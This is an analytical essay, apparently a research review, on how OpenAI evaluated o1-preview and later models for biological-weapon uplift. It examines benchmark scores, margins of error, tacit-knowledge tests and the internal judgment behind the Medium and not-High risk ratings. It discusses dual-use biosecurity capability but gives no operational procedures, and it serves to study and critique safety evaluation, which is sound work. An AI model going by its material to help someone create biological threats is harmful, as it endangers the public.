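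Adding six biologists with only the internet would not have helped much, because two groups of six can reliably detect only an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations or larger, by the approximation used earlier for the GPT-4 trial. OpenAI could have improved the evidence more cheaply by grading the six biologists' answers in the same way as those it already had from internet-only experts in the GPT-4o trial, and publishing the two sets of scores together. The comparison would have been rough, given the lack of random assignment and the week allowed for the work, but it would at least have compared experts with the model to experts without it.

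### Biological software

OpenAI also tested whether the models could act as agents and carry out computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do. One task involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Another was to find a published genetic sequence in a public database, and a third was to order DNA from a commercial supplier. Some runs used a web-browsing system from Ranger, a software-testing company, and others used OpenAI's own setups.

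| Success rate over ten attempts | AlphaFold | Finding a sequence | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Ranger browser | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, Ranger browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1-preview, Ranger browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1-mini, Ranger browser | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-preview, other set-up | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview without safety training, other set-up | 0% | 0% | 0% |
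| o1-mini with or without safety training, other set-up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are erratic. o1-preview found the sequence every time in one set-up and never in the other. Its pre-mitigation version, which was supposed to show the most the model could do, failed at everything. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, did best overall. The scores seem to have depended at least as much on the surrounding software as on the model. A score of zero is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18.

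OpenAI concluded that the models could not yet automate biological tasks of this kind. The o3-mini card adds results for the full o1, which found the sequence in 83% of attempts in OpenAI's set-up and 17% with Ranger's browser, and never completed either of the other tasks. Ten attempts cannot produce either percentage, but twelve can. By then OpenAI had concluded that models could not yet *fully* automate such work, and it noted that several performed strongly on some tasks.

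These tasks don't matter much for Medium, because experts can order DNA and search a database themselves. The tasks are more relevant to Critical, which covers a model that can complete the whole process without human intervention.

### From the results to the rating

OpenAI did not set out step by step how these results led to a Medium rating, but the argument needs something like the following.

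| Claim | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The models give accurate answers about known threats | Long-form scores | Measurement, by an automatic grader |
| Their answers are better than those of experts with the internet | Expert comparisons | Measurement of 44 biologists' preferences |
| Experts do better with the model than without it | Six users' reports | Opinion |
| Better written answers mean a greater ability to create a threat | Gryphon Scientific's choice of questions | Opinion |
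| The improvement is "meaningful" | The Safety Advisory Group's judgment | Opinion |

The definition of Medium depends on whether experts do better with the model, and the claim that they do has some of the weakest support. OpenAI knew how to test this claim. The sample scorecard in its framework describes a comparison of experts with and without the model, and the company had run similar comparisons for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

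Inferring ability from written answers is less of a problem for experts than for beginners, but the questions still have to cover the things that hold experts back. OpenAI keeps the questions secret for good reason, so outsiders cannot check whether they do.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how Medium is interpreted. If Medium requires only faster access to critical information, the reports of all six biologists support the rating. If the model must let experts do something they otherwise couldn't, the most direct evidence is from the two who said they had obtained information they would not have found online. OpenAI had not established Medium on that stricter reading.

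But OpenAI didn't need to prove that o1 posed a Medium risk to justify the rating. Reasonable suspicion was enough, because OpenAI had warned in January about the consequences of missing dangers, and rating the model too high at this level would do little harm. A Medium rating required no additional safeguards, although OpenAI later reported stepping up its monitoring for CBRN misuse because of the Medium ratings.

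The evidence amounted to more than a suspicion. If o1-preview had been no more useful than a search engine, it's hard to see why biologists would have so often preferred its answers to the best answers experts had written using one. The tests' errors were also partly independent. A bias in the automatic grader could not have affected the 44 evaluators, and a bias in either the grader or the evaluators could not have affected the six users. However, all three tests used the long-form questions, so a flaw in those questions would have affected all three.

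OpenAI also regards its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or months of practice could get more out of a model. This is another reason to round the rating up.

The main objection to calling the rating cautious is that OpenAI had not shown the same caution with GPT-4o. It rated GPT-4o Low in August, after a randomised trial in which novices appeared to gain a lot from the model, then rated o1-preview Medium in September without a trial. Both ratings could be correct, since o1-preview was clearly the stronger model, but OpenAI published no rule that would have led to both.

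### Saturation

The long-form test soon stopped helping to tell new models apart. In January 2025 OpenAI noted that it was "reaching a point of saturation", because pre-mitigation models seemed able to synthesize this sort of information quite well. Saturation normally means that scores are close to the maximum. But OpenAI highlighted that o3-mini had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or passed more than 20% of the time on each of the four stages after ideation. A model can do that and still fail most of its attempts, so OpenAI may have meant only that new models were all meeting this threshold.

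A month later, OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reported scores above 20% on all five stages, including ideation, for a model that can research a question across many websites. OpenAI repeated the remark about saturation and no longer listed the expert comparisons, the expert probing or the software tasks among its biological tests. In August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which still used o1-preview as the grader, reported that the refusal-free versions of the company's new open models seemed able to handle all five stages, as did three models from Chinese competitors, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1.

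## Tests of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

In September 2024, OpenAI relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether o1-preview and o1-mini could help with hands-on laboratory work, because its evaluations with Los Alamos were not ready. o1-preview did about as well as human experts on one set and worse on another, and OpenAI published no human scores for the third. By January 2025 the company was using harder tests, and o1's performance relative to experts varied widely from test to test.

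### What a written test can reach

People use "tacit knowledge" to mean at least three things: unpublished facts, troubleshooting judgment, and manual skill. Suppose a beginner is growing cells in a dish and they keep dying. The cause could be that these cells do badly in one supplier's growth medium, a fact that people in the field tell each other but rarely put in a paper. To find the cause, someone experienced looks at the cells, asks when they began to die, and judges which of a dozen steps to check first. The remedy may then require manual skill, such as detaching the cells from the dish without damaging them.

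A written question can directly test whether a model knows an unpublished fact, but it tests troubleshooting judgment only in part, because the question's writer has already noticed and described the relevant symptoms. At the bench, a beginner has to do this and may give the model the wrong details. Real troubleshooting also takes several rounds, with each failed guess narrowing down the next, whereas most test questions allow one answer.

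Written tests cannot measure hands-on skill at all. They can check whether a model correctly describes how to detach the cells, but only a trial with people can show whether reading the description helps. The tests could at most show whether the models had the knowledge needed to coach a beginner, so they address OpenAI's claim about hands-on skill only indirectly.

### The September scores

Two of OpenAI's three question sets, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, come from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology questions built by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each ProtocolQA question presents a flawed laboratory protocol, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. Cloning Scenarios questions cover multi-step projects for copying and recombining DNA.

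Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI write the other set, which covers the same five stages as the long-form questions. Its tacit-knowledge questions cover unpublished facts that people would normally learn from a paper's authors or from people they know in the field. Its troubleshooting questions have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol.

Each model answered every question 32 times, and OpenAI scored the model's most frequent answer. The expert scores in the table are LAB-Bench's published scores, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also uses as baselines. The experts could use the internet.

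| | ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | Gryphon set (number not given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 63.9% | 39.4% | 70.0% |
| o1-mini, with safety training | 67.6% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 74.5% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| o1-preview, with safety training | 73.1% | 36.4% | 66.7% |
| Human experts | About 79% | About 60% | Not given |

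The o1-preview that OpenAI released did better on ProtocolQA than the table shows. The table's results are for a near-final version, and OpenAI notes that the final one scored 81%. That is eight or nine more correct answers than the near-final version with safety training gave, and it is also higher than the pre-mitigation version's score.

With 108 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither 74.5% nor 81% is clearly different from the experts' 79%. o1-preview seems to have troubleshot these protocols about as well as experts with the internet, at least when it could choose from a list of answers. The card compares the models only with GPT-4o and omits the experts' score.

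### The arithmetic of small tests

A score of 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios is 13 correct answers out of 33, and 36.4% is 12, so a single question moves the score by three points. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test had used a different sample of similar questions:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a share of correct answers p = 0.394 and n = 33 questions, the standard error is about 8.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 56%. o1-preview was therefore probably worse than the experts, who scored about 60%, but the test gives only a rough estimate of how much worse. The gap is about seven questions, and the experts' score also has a margin of error.

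The coarse scale also helps explain why four of the five models scored exactly the same. Two unrelated models of this ability would tie about one time in ten, but four out of five would tie less than one time in a hundred, so the scale isn't enough to explain the result by itself. These models were related, however, since they came from one company, two were versions of the same o1-mini, and all five answered the same questions. If all five matched on 25 questions, right or wrong, and each had an even chance on each of the other eight, the chance of a four-way tie would rise to about 4%. It would be higher still if their strengths and weaknesses overlapped more.

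Either way, the tie is weak evidence that o1-preview was no better than GPT-4o at planning this kind of work. A true improvement of ten percentage points would have added about three correct answers, little more than the difference expected from chance.

On the Gryphon set, OpenAI described the pre-mitigation o1-preview and o1-mini as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o". o1-preview led by 2.4 points, but the versions with safety training had no lead. OpenAI did not give the number of questions, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error and have little reason to treat the lead as real. If exactly one of o1-preview and GPT-4o was right on only a tenth of the questions, a 2.4-point lead would need about 670 questions to be statistically significant. If they differed more often, it would need more.

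### The government institutes' tests of o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, examined a version of the full o1 shortly before its release in December 2024. Both tested it on biology, but the UK institute did not publish its findings, so the biology chapter of their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers only the US institute's work. That work used five of the eight LAB-Bench question sets.

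o1 did worse than the human experts on four of the five, including ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, and about as well as they did at reading tables from research papers. The ProtocolQA result looks inconsistent with o1-preview's 81%, but the scoring was different. OpenAI had used a vote over 32 answers, while US AISI's main results did not use voting. US AISI also adjusted the human baseline upwards. The experts had been allowed to skip questions and the models had not, so it credited the experts with the points they would have won on average by guessing.

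US AISI also gave o1 tools for these questions, while OpenAI's September card does not mention any. The human experts had used outside tools for Cloning Scenarios and for SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. To make the comparison closer, US AISI let the models write and run Python code with packages for handling sequences and simulating cloning.

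Tools greatly improved o1's performance on SeqQA, bringing it close to the experts, but helped only slightly on Cloning Scenarios. However, when US AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 with tools matched the experts.

This result matters because Cloning Scenarios had shown the clearest gap between models and experts in September, although with only 33 questions, chance could have affected it considerably. A beginner could realistically use a model this way, asking a question 20 times and counting the answers without knowing which one is right. US AISI pointed out that its tests cost far less than paying people to do the same tasks, so its results may understate what a model could achieve on a comparable budget.

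However, when US AISI repeated the tests without tools and let the models decline to answer for lack of information, o1 attempted fewer questions than the experts had and still got a smaller share of its attempts right. Giving wrong answers when it could have declined is a serious weakness in a coach, because a beginner may be unable to spot them.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 was generally comparable in biology to the best of the other models tested, all of which were already public. The institutes had only a short time with the model, and the version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to work around these problems, but thought a version better suited to using tools might perform better.

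US AISI also tested the models on 200 SeqQA questions with the answer options removed. o1 and most of the other models did worse on four of the five types of question. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close. For instance, it gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 units when the correct answer was 379. With options to choose from, a model that calculates 380 can pick the nearest number. The multiple-choice score may therefore overstate a model's ability on tasks that need an exact answer, but an error of one unit in 379 may not matter much to someone identifying a fragment in the laboratory.

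### ProtocolQA without the options

In January 2025, OpenAI also turned all 108 ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions for the o3-mini card, a format which it considered harder and more realistic. It had 19 scientists, all with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, answer the new version.

The scientists' median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. o3-mini scored 23%, and o1 and o1-preview scored about the same. o1-preview had earlier matched the experts, but now it scored little more than half as high as the median expert.

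Lucky guesses explain only part of this fall. A model that knew 23% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 42% (23 + 77/4) on the multiple-choice version, but o1-preview scored almost twice that.

Elimination probably explains more. A troubleshooting question lists possible causes, and a model that could not have named the right one may still see that most of the others could not have produced the result. A strong hint can also remind the model of something it would not have thought of by itself. Nobody supplies such a list in a real laboratory, so the open-ended version is a better test of whether a model can diagnose a failure.

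The short-answer format has problems too. The experts' score also fell, from about 79% to a median of 42%, even though OpenAI described the errors in the protocols as "egregious". The two scores came from different people working under different conditions, so the size of the fall is only a rough guide. Still, most of the PhD scientists missed more than half of the errors, and some of their answers may have been reasonable but not matched the answer key. An experiment can fail for several reasons, and the key may recognise only one of them.

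OpenAI may also have changed how it scored the models' answers. On the Gryphon questions, no model scored above 68% in January, although o1-mini had scored 70% in September. In the January card, OpenAI describes its margins of error in terms of single attempts, which usually score lower than a vote over 32 attempts. If OpenAI scored the open-ended questions on single attempts, some of o1-preview's drop came from the scoring change rather than the options.

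Grading a single short answer can also understate how useful a model is. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) found they had to tell models to name one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. The benchmark gives credit only for the right error. A beginner with five suggestions could try them all. A list that includes the right answer is useful if each attempt takes an afternoon, but much less useful if each takes three weeks and uses up scarce material.

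### Other tests in the January card

o1 looked much stronger on virology. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had written 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where some of the judgment depends on images. o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o and the highest of any model in the card. The average human score was 40%, according to OpenAI's later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. With 350 questions, the standard error is under 3 points, so chance does not explain o1's lead.

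The images make these questions closer to lab work than a purely verbal description would, because the model has to interpret some of the evidence itself. But someone still chose what to photograph, and the questions were multiple choice, with one correct option. If removing the options from ProtocolQA could turn a tie with the experts into a much lower score, the same might happen here, but neither card reports an open-ended version.

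Models do not always trail experts on questions without answer options. On BioLP-Bench, which asks for short answers about mistakes in laboratory protocols, o3-mini reached the expert baseline of 38.4%. However, the benchmark's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, an average of 73 per protocol, so a model that happens to know a few of them well could score much higher. OpenAI regarded the open-ended ProtocolQA as more diverse and better verified, and included BioLP-Bench mainly for context.

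Models can rank differently even on tests that look alike. In mid-2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that OpenAI's o4-mini led on BioLP-Bench with 45.1%, about 8 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, with 69.4% to o4-mini's 64.8%. The ProtocolQA difference is within the margin of error, but the two results are a reason not to treat either score as a general measure of troubleshooting ability.

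OpenAI also wrote 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had faced in their careers and whose solutions were not widely known. o3-mini did about as well as the o1 models. In the example OpenAI published, the model may list up to three actions and passes only if one of them is the step the expert had in mind. This format tests unpublished knowledge about as directly as a written question can, but a different remedy that also worked would get no credit. OpenAI treated the results only as context.

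### Which expert to compare with

The January card added human scores for the Gryphon questions. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. o1 and nearly every other model scored between those two figures.

The models did much better than the individual baseline but clearly worse than the group baseline. Pooling answers makes a group look better than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. If nine people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 73% of the time. People who work on different things also know different unpublished facts. Asking one model 32 times removes some random mistakes but doesn't add a second person's experience.

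The consensus is the better comparison for judging whether a model could replace a whole team of specialists. The comparison with individuals seems more relevant to a beginner, since access to even one good specialist would be much more help than most beginners have. Neither comparison measures uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do.

The individual baseline also makes GPT-4o's September result look odd. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on these questions, which is higher than at least four in five experts scored, according to the January figures. OpenAI had rated it Low in August, although the framework lists help with tacit knowledge as an example of Medium assistance. Perhaps the questions were less obscure than OpenAI intended, or perhaps GPT-4o could already supply much of what specialists learn from colleagues. Outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI has not published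 the questions, though keeping them private means that models cannot have been trained on an online copy of the answers.

### Where later models stand

In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* still showed every model below the median expert on the open-ended ProtocolQA, and none above the expert consensus on the Gryphon set. o3, a successor to o1, did best on both. The card added TroubleshootingBench, designed to avoid testing models on published protocols they may have seen in training. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure. Among twelve other PhD experts who took the test, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, and every model scored lower.

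Outside experts had urged OpenAI to add an uncontaminated test of this kind. They had also recommended that it stop using ProtocolQA in its risk thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. Both positions are understandable, because the open-ended ProtocolQA was flawed but was also one of the few tests on which models still did clearly worse than experts.

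That gap has since narrowed. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, just above the median expert but still below the consensus. On the original Cloning Scenarios, the set on which o1-preview did worst, Laurent and colleagues report that models have surpassed the human baseline, though they repeat an earlier caution about how well that baseline was measured.

They responded with a harder benchmark that drops multiple choice, uses longer protocols, and requires models to design a complete cloning procedure, which a program checks by simulation. Models including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 26 and 46 points lower on the new tasks than on the corresponding old ones. Stronger models are now available, so these scores are probably out of date, but they show how far high scores can fall when the tasks become more realistic.

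Other researchers have looked for better ways to test judgment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) turns changes that scientists made to published protocols into 149 open-ended questions. Scientists with PhDs and at least three years at the bench reviewed each question. The scoring checks whether an answer addresses how a change affects later steps, which a list of isolated facts would not do. This is closer to what a good adviser does, although the test still assesses only written answers.

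AI models now score well above experts on some specialised tests. SecureBio gave a pre-release OpenAI model a test of molecular-biology methods and described the results in an undated report. The model scored 56.2%, higher than any of the human specialists who had taken the test. SecureBio noted that earlier OpenAI models had also outscored all of these specialists.

Models have also begun to reduce the need for some manual skills that a written test cannot measure. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol for a liquid-handling robot, which moves and mixes small volumes automatically, and the robot assembled DNA with it. Someone with such a robot needs less pipetting skill for that step, though a person still has to supply the materials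 and set up the equipment.

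## How internal judgment turned scores into a rating

OpenAI compared o1-preview's biology test scores with "indicators", which link test results to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group then decided what the results meant, so the rating was not calculated from the scores. OpenAI published no score threshold for a High biology rating, and it explained why the rating was not High in a single sentence about hands-on laboratory skill.

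### From indicator to level

According to OpenAI's September card, the Preparedness team ran the tests and used the indicators to suggest a risk level, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed both. If a model had met an indicator's threshold, or seemed to be approaching it, the group analysed the data further before deciding whether the model had reached that risk level.

An indicator therefore prompts a closer look, and reviewers may decide that the concern is unfounded. Some discretion is sensible because tests can be faulty. The erratic results on biological software, for example, would have been a poor basis for an automatic rule. But outsiders can check such a decision only if they know where the threshold was and why the group followed or overrode it.

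| Step | Who took it | What OpenAI published about it for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Preparedness team | The scores, some only as bars on a chart |
| Compare the scores with the thresholds | Preparedness team | Nothing about where the thresholds were |
| Analyse further if a score is near or past a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Nothing about what this analysis found |
| Settle the level | Safety Advisory Group | Medium, with a three-sentence summary |

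The group was not independent of the people who would decide on the release. Under the beta framework, OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and its chair, and the chair made any final decisions for the group. The chief executive or their designee could also decide without the group's participation. The board provided a further check by forming a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the authority to delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). These arrangements don't show that anyone pressured the group over o1, but they make published thresholds more valuable, since outsiders could then check whether the group had applied the same standard to each model.

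### The thresholds OpenAI did and did not publish

OpenAI came closest to publishing a biology threshold in its January 2025 card for o3-mini, where it highlighted a mark of twice GPT-4o's pass rate, or more than 20%, on a long-form stage. OpenAI did not call this an indicator threshold or say that it had used the same figures for o1-preview.

If the condition was a threshold, it was a low one. A model meets it by doubling GPT-4o's pass rate on a stage or by exceeding 20%, whichever is lower. If GPT-4o passed 3% of the time, a new model would need only 6%. Righetti, in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, read GPT-4o's September scores on these questions as possibly close to zero, in which case doubling them would mean very little. A low threshold is reasonable for an early warning, but it can't mark the point at which a model becomes able to help a beginner build a weapon.

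Later ratings confirm that a score of 20% was not enough for a High rating. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% on all five stages, but the Safety Advisory Group rated neither model High, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. So the group either required a much higher score on this test for a High rating or relied on something else.

OpenAI disclosed more about its thresholds for other risks. For persuasion, the September card compares models with human writers and puts "clear superhuman performance" above the 95th percentile. OpenAI did not explicitly call that mark the High threshold, but readers can see that o1-preview fell short of it, at about the 82nd percentile. In the February 2025 card for deep research, OpenAI compared the model's scores on hacking challenges with both a Medium and a High threshold. With web browsing, the model solved 70% of the professional-level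 challenges, which was still below High, though OpenAI did not publish the High figure. The same card has no such comparison for the biology results.

Secrecy about dangerous information doesn't explain the difference very well, because nobody could learn how to make a pathogen from a pass mark. Perhaps OpenAI had not yet settled on a High threshold for these tests, in which case the group had to judge o1-preview to be below High without one.

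OpenAI addressed part of this problem in its revised policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, and the group combines the test results with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The group can find that a model has crossed the High threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study. The policy does not list the indicative thresholds.

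The same revision dropped Low and Medium because, according to OpenAI, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is a slight exaggeration, since in January OpenAI had attributed some extra monitoring to the Medium ratings. If Medium changed so little, the finding with practical consequences in September 2024 was that o1-preview was *not High*, although most of the biology evidence concerned whether it was Medium.

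### The argument about hands-on skill

OpenAI's sentence against High can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Creating a biological threat requires hands-on laboratory skills.
2. The models cannot replace those skills.
3. Therefore, the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

The conclusion follows only if non-experts lack the skills and cannot acquire them with the model's help. A driving instructor cannot replace a pupil's hands and feet, but can still teach the pupil to drive. The comparison overstates the model's abilities, since an instructor can see the road and o1-preview would have only what a beginner typed, but a model that cannot replace a skill could still help someone learn it.

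The framework's definition of High also concerns "meaningfully improved assistance", while replacing people altogether falls under Critical. Taken literally, OpenAI's second premise rules out only that part of Critical and does not settle whether o1-preview was High.

More charitably, "replace" may have been shorthand for "make up for the lack of". The definition of High is also demanding, since the assistance has to be enough for the beginner to succeed. Even then, the premise could mean quite different things.

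| What "cannot replace" could mean | Which models it covers | What evidence it needs | What it implies about beginners and High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text model cannot do physical work | All text models | None | Nothing, because High is about assistance |
| Written advice cannot make up for a beginner's lack of skill | All text models | Studies of people learning laboratory work from text | No text model could be High |
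| This model's advice is not good enough to get a beginner through | o1-preview and o1-mini | A trial with beginners, or clear failure on something easier | These two models are not High |

If the premise covers all text models, no test score could have changed the rating. OpenAI could have written the same sentence even if o1-preview had answered every troubleshooting question perfectly. A text model could then have reached High only by helping an expert develop a novel threat.

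OpenAI probably did not mean this. It included tests of laboratory troubleshooting in the card and described two of them as "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks", which would be pointless if such success were impossible.

The remaining claim, that these particular models were not good enough, is empirical and needed a test. The direct test would have been a trial with beginners in a laboratory, but, as Righetti pointed out, OpenAI was still developing its laboratory evaluations. The indirect evidence was mixed at best, since o1-preview had roughly matched experts at multiple-choice troubleshooting. OpenAI should have explained why that score was not enough for a High rating, unless the score did not count towards one, in which case the purpose of the test is unclear.

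### The case for OpenAI's conclusion

The best defence of OpenAI starts with the fact that bioterrorism has remained rare although the information is easy to find, so the bottleneck is probably laboratory access and expertise. OpenAI had drawn this lesson from the GPT-4 trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly argues that information is only one part of a chain of steps, and that no harm occurs until somebody has physically made and released something. It adds that researchers had neither detailed models nor empirical studies of how better information changes the risk across the whole chain.

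On this view, the group was right to begin with a strong presumption against High, and a good exam score should not have moved it far. Suppose the group had thought there was a 5% chance that o1-preview could get a beginner through the laboratory work. Suppose also that a model with this ability would match experts on a troubleshooting test 90% of the time, and a model without it would do so 50% of the time. After a match, the probability rises to

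(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could see o1-preview tie with experts and still reasonably believe it was not High. A 9% chance of High may or may not be acceptable just before a public release. The published argument doesn't address this, and the framework did not state how confident the group had to be.

The September card contains some further support for OpenAI's rating that its biology summary does not use. Outside scientists who tried the models on ordinary scientific tasks found that the answers sometimes left out explosion hazards or suggested unsuitable containers for chemicals. OpenAI concluded that people should not rely on the model where physical safety was at stake. Advice with such errors would also be of little use to a beginner. These were qualitative observations, though, and the same scientists found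 a couple of questions with possible harmful uses that o1-preview answered correctly and GPT-4o did not.

The historical argument also has a weakness. It draws on a period when beginners had books, papers and search engines, none of which could answer a follow-up question about a failed experiment. If lack of skill has been what held beginners back, the important question is whether a new model helps them overcome it, and the historical record cannot show this.

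Some researchers also reject the first premise, or at least the usual reason for believing it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overrate the importance of tacit knowledge, because a model can put into words much of what a technical project needs to succeed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and concluded from the accuracy of the guidance that such models could already guide a motivated user.

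If Brent and McKelvey are right, even OpenAI's Low rating for GPT-4o was a mistake, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The bomb-maker is a single case, they chose him because he succeeded, and he worked with chemicals rather than living material. The conversations show what the models could explain, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. Brent and McKelvey do give good reasons to doubt that written advice is useless in the lab, so OpenAI's premise needs testing.

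### "Cannot yet replace"

In the January 2025 card for o3-mini, OpenAI repeated the September summary almost word for word, but added "yet", writing that creating a threat requires skills "that the models cannot yet replace". This limits the claim to current models and allows that better ones might overturn it, whereas the September wording could be read as a permanent fact about text models.

OpenAI dropped that sentence a month later in the deep research card. It kept the finding that the model could help experts, and added that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, a capability that would earn a High rating. OpenAI was now treating written tests as evidence about novices, which makes sense only if a text model can help someone who lacks laboratory skill.

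The April 2025 framework made this explicit by listing "assistance with laboratory work" among the capabilities it tracks. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that physical access to laboratories and materials was the remaining barrier, but that such barriers were "not absolute". OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

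The September conclusion could still have been right about o1-preview, even if it didn't hold for later models, because models improved quickly in those months. But OpenAI had not published a laboratory result that explained the change, so the shift seems to have come from better scores on written tests and a greater willingness to draw conclusions about beginners from them.

### Judgment calls around the numbers

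The group also had to decide how far to trust the scores. OpenAI had tested a near-final version of o1-preview with safety training, and the final version sometimes improved on it by more than the slight gains OpenAI described. On hacking challenges, the final version solved 43% of the high-school-level tasks, up from 26.7%, and 7.3% of the professional ones, up from 2.5%. Among the biology tests, OpenAI gave a final score only for ProtocolQA. It had promised to note improvements "where appropriate", so the other scores may have changed little, but readers cannot be sure.

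The group's cautious decision to give the models no credit for their refusal training was easier to defend. OpenAI later went further and called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" to judging safeguards. But this caution had little effect on the company, since it could launch a Medium model with or without that credit. Choosing High over Medium out of caution would have had much greater consequences for it.

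OpenAI rarely described how reviewers handled a possible High rating, but it did so for its tests of o3-mini on nuclear and radiological weapons. A contractor trained ten experts on the framework's definitions, and they rated 123 conversations with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. After several other experts reviewed the High ratings, all eight were lowered to Medium or Low.

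A second look at the most serious ratings is good practice, and the first raters may have been wrong. But OpenAI does not mention a similar review of the Low and Medium ratings. If reviewers re-examine only the High ratings, they can correct only ratings that were too high, and the final count will tend to understate the risk.

OpenAI cautions that its results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. Of its caveats, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a finding that a model is not High. In September, METR, an outside evaluator, had raised a similar concern about o1-preview, saying it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously.

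Suppose a model's score is a lower bound on the score it could reach with the best possible use. If the score is above the threshold for a risk level, the model has reached that level. If the score is below the threshold, the model's best possible score could still be above it, so the test doesn't settle whether the model has reached the level.

Test results of this kind can therefore show that a model is at least Medium, but not, on their own, that it is below High. For that, the group also had to estimate the margin m by which the model might beat its score s, and check that s + m was still below the High threshold. OpenAI published neither m nor the threshold for any of o1-preview's biology tests.

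## Whether the tests could rule out High

Tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities, so they can show that it is able to do something but not that it is unable. A low score may come from a bad prompt, missing software or a grader that rejects correct answers, and somebody may get a better result later. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that current testing methods cannot overcome this limitation, though they think evaluators can assess some forms of misuse with enough effort.

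OpenAI's two biology findings were that o1-preview helps experts with planning and that it does not enable non-experts. A few good examples could support the first, but the second covers every beginner and every way of using the model, including ways nobody had tried by September 2024.

Evidence can still make such a denial reasonable. The usual method is a rule-out test, which is easier than the real task. If a model fails it, evaluators can reasonably conclude, without running the real task, that the model would fail that too. A model that passes may or may not be able to do the real task.

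### Righetti's two conditions

Luca Righetti applied this reasoning to o1-preview in October 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He argued that a test of the model alone supports OpenAI's denial only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. The table shows whether the three multiple-choice sets that OpenAI used in place of laboratory tests meet each condition.

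| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably: it covers basic protocols and supplies the possible answers | No: it did about as well as experts with the internet |
| Gryphon set | Hard to tell: the facts are obscure and the questions are secret | Unclear: OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios | No: the questions are intricate, and some threats involve no cloning | It scored well below experts, but apparently without their software |

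None of the three tests meets both conditions. o1-preview did worst on Cloning Scenarios, but failing that test is the weakest evidence against a High rating. Experts typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each question, and FutureHouse wrote the questions to find out whether models can assist professional biologists with new research. Righetti points out that the cloning work for some viruses may be easier than these questions. A novice could therefore get useful help from a model that fails the test.

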